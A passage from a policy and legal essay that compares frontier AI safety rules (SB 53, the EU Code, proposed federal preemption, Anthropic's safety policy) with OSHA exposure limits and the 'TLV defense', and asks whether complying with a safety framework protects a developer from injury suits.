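METR's investigation of Anthropic provides some evidence that computing is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's capability. The test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. The models may still have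 used far more than 10^26 operations, but a regulator who watched only the growth in computing would have missed the acceleration. The finding covers one company and relies on that company's own version of a capability index.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on a problem or by running many copies together. Neither threshold includes that computing.

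Outsiders can't easily check which developers are above the computing threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was not on Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models over 10^26 operations, although OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. Either OpenAI used less computing than that, or Epoch did not have enough information to tell.

The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold through a delegated act, and it can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. California has neither option. New York and Illinois have copied California's computing and revenue thresholds, so three legislatures would have to act to change them and keep the state laws consistent.

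### Could Congress freeze the state laws?

Congress can override state law, which would prevent California from updating SB 53. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, as CSIS recounts. In December 2025 a Trump executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The President cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

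In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override both existing and future state AI laws. Overriding future laws would create the greater risk of freezing the rules, because states could not respond if the national law proved too weak.

The administration became more concerned about safety after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered some form of government review of the most capable models before their release. Its June executive order created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

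OpenAI supports a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues that differing state laws would confuse consumers and divert developers' resources from safety. He adds that federal experts are better placed than states to test models for national security risks because they have access to classified systems. He calls the proposals in Congress, including one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a productive step.

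A national law could be stricter than SB 53 at first. Lehane wants it to require independent audits, a requirement that California's legislature rejected. Until Congress acts, he wants states to pass laws that mirror one another, and he warns against "policy creep". If states followed this advice, they might hesitate to improve their laws even without a federal ban on doing so.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked. thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin said some of its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law that overrides SB 53. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described its proposals as an "early outline" of possible legislation.

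The OSH Act also overrides many state safety rules, but a state with an approved programme can set stricter limits than OSHA's. That is why some states could keep the 1989 limits after a court struck down the federal ones. A federal AI law could set a minimum and let states require more. If it instead barred states from requiring more and included a fixed computing threshold, only Congress could change the threshold, unless the law gave that power to an agency. Congress could be slow to amend the law, as it has been with the OSH Act.

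### Do procedural duties last longer than numbers?

The best argument for requiring a process instead of a number is that a process can keep up with the technology. SB 53 requires developers to define and assess capability thresholds, so they can add new tests without waiting for the legislature. The EU Code often requires "state of the art" methods, and its requirements can therefore rise as methods improve.

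A numerical safety requirement can quickly become a problem, as Anthropic found. Its first policy included a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it revised the requirement. If California had written the buffer into law in 2023, developers would have had a legal duty that at least one of them did not know how to meet. The wording of a threshold can also need clarifying soon after publication. Five weeks after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in AI research referred to the capabilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers.

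The best reply is that a duty without a numerical limit may never make a developer do anything it would not have done anyway. In a second post on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thezvi wrote that the policy relied on trust because the company could change it at any time, and that little in it was likely to bind the company. OSHA's 1971 limit for arsenic was fifty times as high as its 1978 limit, but an employer that exceeded the 1971 limit was breaking the law and could not raise it.

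Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows the difficulty. The company considers the threshold met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range that included 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

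Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they show how much depends on the company's judgement even when the threshold contains a number.

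Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop either. When a model crosses it, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted, and a delay if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The version in force until February would have required an affirmative case at a lower level of capability.

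Numerical limits can be kept up to date. ACGIH revised its exposure limits every year, while OSHA's stayed the same because section 6(b) made them so hard to change. Legislators could put the duty in a statute and let a public agency set the numbers under a quicker procedure, as the EU has done for its computing threshold. The agency would need the expertise to choose sensible numbers and the independence not to weaken them whenever companies complained.

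Amodei now wants legislation to include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has voluntarily introduced one, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. Evaluators working inside the company could easily check whether 14 days had passed. Nobody yet knows whether that is long enough to find a dangerous flaw, so a legislature that copied the figure into law would also need to decide who could change it.

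## Does meeting the legal rule protect a company from blame?

Meeting a legal limit usually helps a company in court, but it rarely decides the case. American judges generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury can weigh against other evidence. A few statutes give compliance more weight, but it helps a company much less if the company knew the limit was too weak.

### The "TLV defense"

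Workers who become ill from a chemical usually cannot sue their employer for negligence, because workers' compensation replaces that right. Many sue the chemical's manufacturer instead. Castleman and Ziem describe the "threshold limit value (TLV) defense" that manufacturers used in these suits. The manufacturer tells the jury that it considered exposures up to the TLV safe and did not expect higher ones, so it could not have foreseen the harm. If the worker's exposure was below the TLV, the manufacturer can also deny that its product caused the illness.

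A manufacturer's claim that it could not have foreseen harm from exposures below the limit is weak if it had private evidence of such harm. ACGIH's own warning that a threshold limit value (TLV) does not protect everyone undermines the claim that exposure below the limit did not cause a worker's injury.

Both claims rely on ACGIH's reputation, so manufacturers could have made them even if OSHA had never adopted the list. But after 1971, they could add that federal law allowed the exposure. Hurwitz and Lu suggest in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) that government-linked standards may persuade juries more than purely private ones.

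### Compliance as evidence in injury suits

The OSH Act neither increases nor reduces an employer's liability under other laws for workplace injuries (section 4(b)(4)). In *Melerine v. Avondale Shipyards* (1981), a federal appeals court held that an injured worker could not sue under the Act and that violating an OSHA standard was at most evidence of negligence.

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on technical standards in injury suits, many of them about machinery and consumer products. Complying with a standard almost never decided a case, and violating one was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. Courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court refused to treat industry custom as the final measure of care because an entire trade might have "unduly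 lagged" behind available technology. Courts also usually treat safety regulations as a minimum, so obeying one does not prove that a company did enough.

The survey may understate how well compliance protects companies in practice, because it leaves out suits that settled and claims nobody brought because the exposure was legal. Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT, and one footnote appears to merge two cases. Their general conclusion fits long-established law, but the individual citations need checking.

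OSHA's rules bind employers, so they are an awkward standard in suits against manufacturers. In 2005, a federal court in Wisconsin called OSHA evidence irrelevant and misleading for that reason. But in 1997, Connecticut's Supreme Court had accepted OSHA compliance as evidence of whether a product was as safe as its users expected.

Compliance is particularly useful against punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. In 2015 a federal court in Georgia rejected a claim for punitive damages over a forklift that met OSHA and industry standards. But Fryc lists cases where courts did not accept compliance as proof of good faith. In one, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and in another, the manufacturer knew about a remaining danger and did not warn people.

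Some states have passed statutes that make compliance a stronger defence. Michigan presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a relevant federal safety standard, although the injured person can try to rebut this. In a 2004 case, the presumption depended partly on OSHA's adoption of standards written by Underwriters Laboratories, a private safety organisation. When a federal agency adopts a private standard, a statute like this makes the companies that follow the standard harder to sue. Texas has a similar presumption for vehicles, but its Supreme Court let an injured person rebut it with evidence that a federal standard did not adequately protect the public.

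### The general duty clause

OSHA itself can sometimes penalise an employer whose air meets the PEL. The OSH Act requires employers to comply with OSHA's standards, and its general duty clause also requires them to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The D.C. Circuit explained how these duties fit together in *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division* (1987).

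General Dynamics built tanks in Detroit, where workers cleaned up leaking hydraulic oil with the solvent trichlorotrifluoroethane. They sometimes poured gallons of it into a tank and then climbed in. The vapour is heavier than air and collects in enclosed spaces, where it can suffocate people or stop their hearts. Fumes overcame one worker in 1982 and made another dizzy in March 1983. The company then posted a bulletin requiring ventilation whenever workers used more than a pint of solvent in an enclosed space. Two more employees became seriously ill that year, and one at a different plant died.

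OSHA's limit for the solvent was an average of 1,000 ppm over eight hours, and OSHA could not prove that anyone's exposure had exceeded it. An eight-hour average is a poor guide to the risk of suffocation. A worker who spends 15 minutes at 30,000 ppm and the rest of the shift in clean air has an average exposure of about 940 ppm, which is legal. OSHA had also cited the company under the general duty clause, but an administrative law judge dismissed that charge because a specific standard already covered the solvent.

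The appeals court disagreed, holding that OSHA has no power to excuse employers from a duty that Congress imposed. "Scienter is the key", the court wrote, using the legal term for knowledge. An employer that knows a standard will not protect its workers from a particular hazard must do more, however carefully it follows the standard. If it doesn't know this, meeting the standard also satisfies its general duty regarding that hazard.

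Under this test, an employer that investigates a danger can end up with a heavier duty than one that never looks. General Dynamics' own bulletin, for example, was evidence that it had recognised the hazard. OSHA must also prove that the employer had a feasible way to remove or greatly reduce the hazard, so the clause is not an easy substitute for a stricter PEL.

The court sent the case back without deciding whether General Dynamics had violated the clause. According to OSHRC, the judge then dismissed the charge again, finding that the tanks were not confined spaces, and both the Labor Department and the union appealed.

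### OSHA's warning and companies' own limits

In October 2013, OSHA gave employers good reason to doubt hundreds of its permissible exposure limits (PELs). The agency's head, David Michaels, said that complying with them "will not guarantee health" (Johnson, 2013, *The truth that sickens and kills*). During the clean-up of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, OSHA had seen workers become ill at exposures below some of the limits. It published tables on its website comparing its PELs with stricter alternatives. For chloroform, OSHA's limit was 50 ppm, ACGIH's was 10 ppm and California's was 2 ppm.

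Under the *General Dynamics* test, an employer that read these tables might know enough to trigger the general duty. But Michaels called the tables "enforcement neutral", meaning that OSHA would not assume employers had seen them or cite a company for ignoring the stricter figures. He also played down the idea that OSHA would often use the general duty clause to enforce those figures. A company that met an outdated PEL was therefore unlikely to be cited for exceeding a stricter one, though an injured worker's lawyer could still quote Michaels to a jury.

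The evidence on whether companies voluntarily use stricter limits is mostly anecdotal. Castleman and Ziem report that Dow had long set internal exposure limits, as had other companies, including the chemical manufacturer Rohm and Haas. This fits the complaint by Hervey Elkins, a longtime member of ACGIH's committee, that industry representatives often proposed TLVs well above their own plants' action levels.

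Castleman and Ziem think regulatory and legal worries discouraged companies from publishing their internal exposure limits. A company that limits exposure to 10 ppm in its own plants will struggle to convince a jury that it thought 100 ppm was safe. Keeping the limits secret also prevented other employers from learning from the companies' research.

### What do the AI laws offer for compliance?

SB 53 gives developers no special defence against injury suits. A large frontier developer that follows its framework avoids the state's fines for breaking it, but someone harmed by its model can still argue that the framework was inadequate. Other laws and bills offer developers more protection from such suits.

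| Law or bill | Benefit of complying | Effect on injury suits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No fine for breaking the framework | No special defence |
| Texas's AI law | A defence for following a recognised risk framework | Apparently none |
| Colorado's original AI Act | A defence against the state's Attorney General | Apparently none |
| Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | A safe harbour | Protection from product liability suits |
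| EU AI Act | The Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine | Depends on national law |

Unlike SB 53, the Texas law gives developers a defence if they follow an outside standard. But that defence appears to apply only to claims under the state's AI law, so it would not be equivalent to the "TLV defense".

The bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont come closer. Fryc explains that a developer would have to test and audit its system according to "industry best practices" and send the state's Attorney General information about the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. A company that deploys someone else's system would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. Because the test for developers depends on industry practice, companies would collectively help decide what protects them from lawsuits.

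The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine, but does not promise a reduction. Hurwitz and Lu point out that even the presumption that comes with following a harmonised standard, which the Code does not provide, covers only compliance with the Act. The effect on an injury claim would depend on the member state's law.

### California's SB 813

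California considered much stronger legal protection in State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813. Under the 2025 draft, private organisations would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. A summary on the legislation-tracking site Plural Policy describes a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over personal injury or property damage. The law firm Pillsbury told developers that certification might protect them legally and improve their reputation.

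By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to write standards for AI audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that the commission's seven members could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Chamber also worried that the standards could become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the safeguards of normal rulemaking. ACGIH had raised a similar objection to governments turning its recommendations into law.

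The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the commission nor the presumption. By 2028 a state agency must develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Developers do not have to hire an approved auditor.

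If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. Courts would probably have treated an audit in much the same way without this provision. The provision also covers unfavourable audits, so an injured person could use a critical report to show that the developer knew about a problem.

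### How a framework can count against its developer

A published AI safety framework records what a company considers dangerous and what it plans to do about it. Chemical companies rarely gave workers anything comparable, and they usually kept their internal limits private.

Suppose a criminal uses Alder's model to make a pathogen. Alder can show the jury its detailed framework as evidence of care. The victims can reply that Alder released the model with filters that fell short of the 99 percent it had promised. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive. If a company departed from its own safety practice and this increased the risk, the departure can be evidence of negligence.

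It is less clear whether breaking the framework would be enough by itself to establish carelessness. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, violating a safety law can be enough if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. In a 2022 case against a Michigan power company, a federal court treated the company's internal standards only as evidence, but accepted that a condition in the company's permit could support a claim of negligence per se.

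Alder wrote its framework itself, as it would write an internal policy, but SB 53 requires the company to comply with it. Courts are more likely to base negligence per se on a specific requirement than on a flexible one, so the 99 percent promise would support the argument better than Birch's promise of a review by managers. The victims would still have to show that the weaker filters helped cause their injuries.

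A voluntary framework would be harder to turn into a legal duty. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts usually want proof that someone relied on the company's promise or that the promise increased the risk. In a 2017 case about financial losses, a federal court rejected the argument that Syngenta, a seed company, had taken on a duty by adopting an industry policy. SB 53 may therefore give injured people an argument they lacked when frameworks were voluntary.

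Birch's vague framework might not protect the company either. A jury could decide that a reasonable developer would have done more than ask its managers to review the tests. If Alder had later reached 99 percent, its framework might even help the victims by showing that better filters were feasible. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted an industry standard as evidence that a machine could have been designed more safely, even though the standard was published after the machine was made.

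Courts are more cautious about using later standards to prove what a company knew earlier. Mississippi's Supreme Court refused to treat a 1975 electrical standard as sufficient proof of what the industry knew in 1974. AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, so lawyers would probably argue about which version shows what a developer knew at the time.

### Could developers still use frameworks as a shield?

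California's AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI system caused the harm autonomously. But under the text published by the news organisation CalMatters, the developer can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. It could therefore argue that nobody could have expected its model to cause a catastrophe, because the model had scored below every threshold in its framework.

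An AI developer could argue that it followed its own safety framework, which would closely resemble the "TLV defense". The argument would be weaker than a chemical manufacturer's, because an outside committee chose the chemical limits, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own thresholds and many of its own tests. An independent evaluation would make the argument more convincing. So would an endorsement in law or from a regulator, if jurors assumed that officials had approved the thresholds and not just required the company to publish them.

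Fryc thinks that following widely adopted standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases, in which an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Hurwitz and Lu's survey gives better grounds for doubting this. Some courts exclude evidence of compliance from certain strict liability cases because those cases are about whether the product was defective, not how careful the company was. Hurwitz and Lu still think courts may be tempted to accept a recognised AI framework as good enough, since judges and jurors cannot easily evaluate a model's design. But AI engineers, unlike doctors, are not licensed professionals, which gives courts less reason to defer to what the industry normally does.

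Courts do not appear to have decided how much weight to give a frontier AI framework in an injury suit. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought after the death of a teenager who had used an AI companion, was an early opportunity to clarify the wider law on AI injuries. A federal judge allowed important claims to proceed in May 2025, but news outlets reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle. The case therefore produced no appeal ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product or how safety standards apply to one. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements to delay such rulings, although companies may still change their practices to avoid lawsuits.
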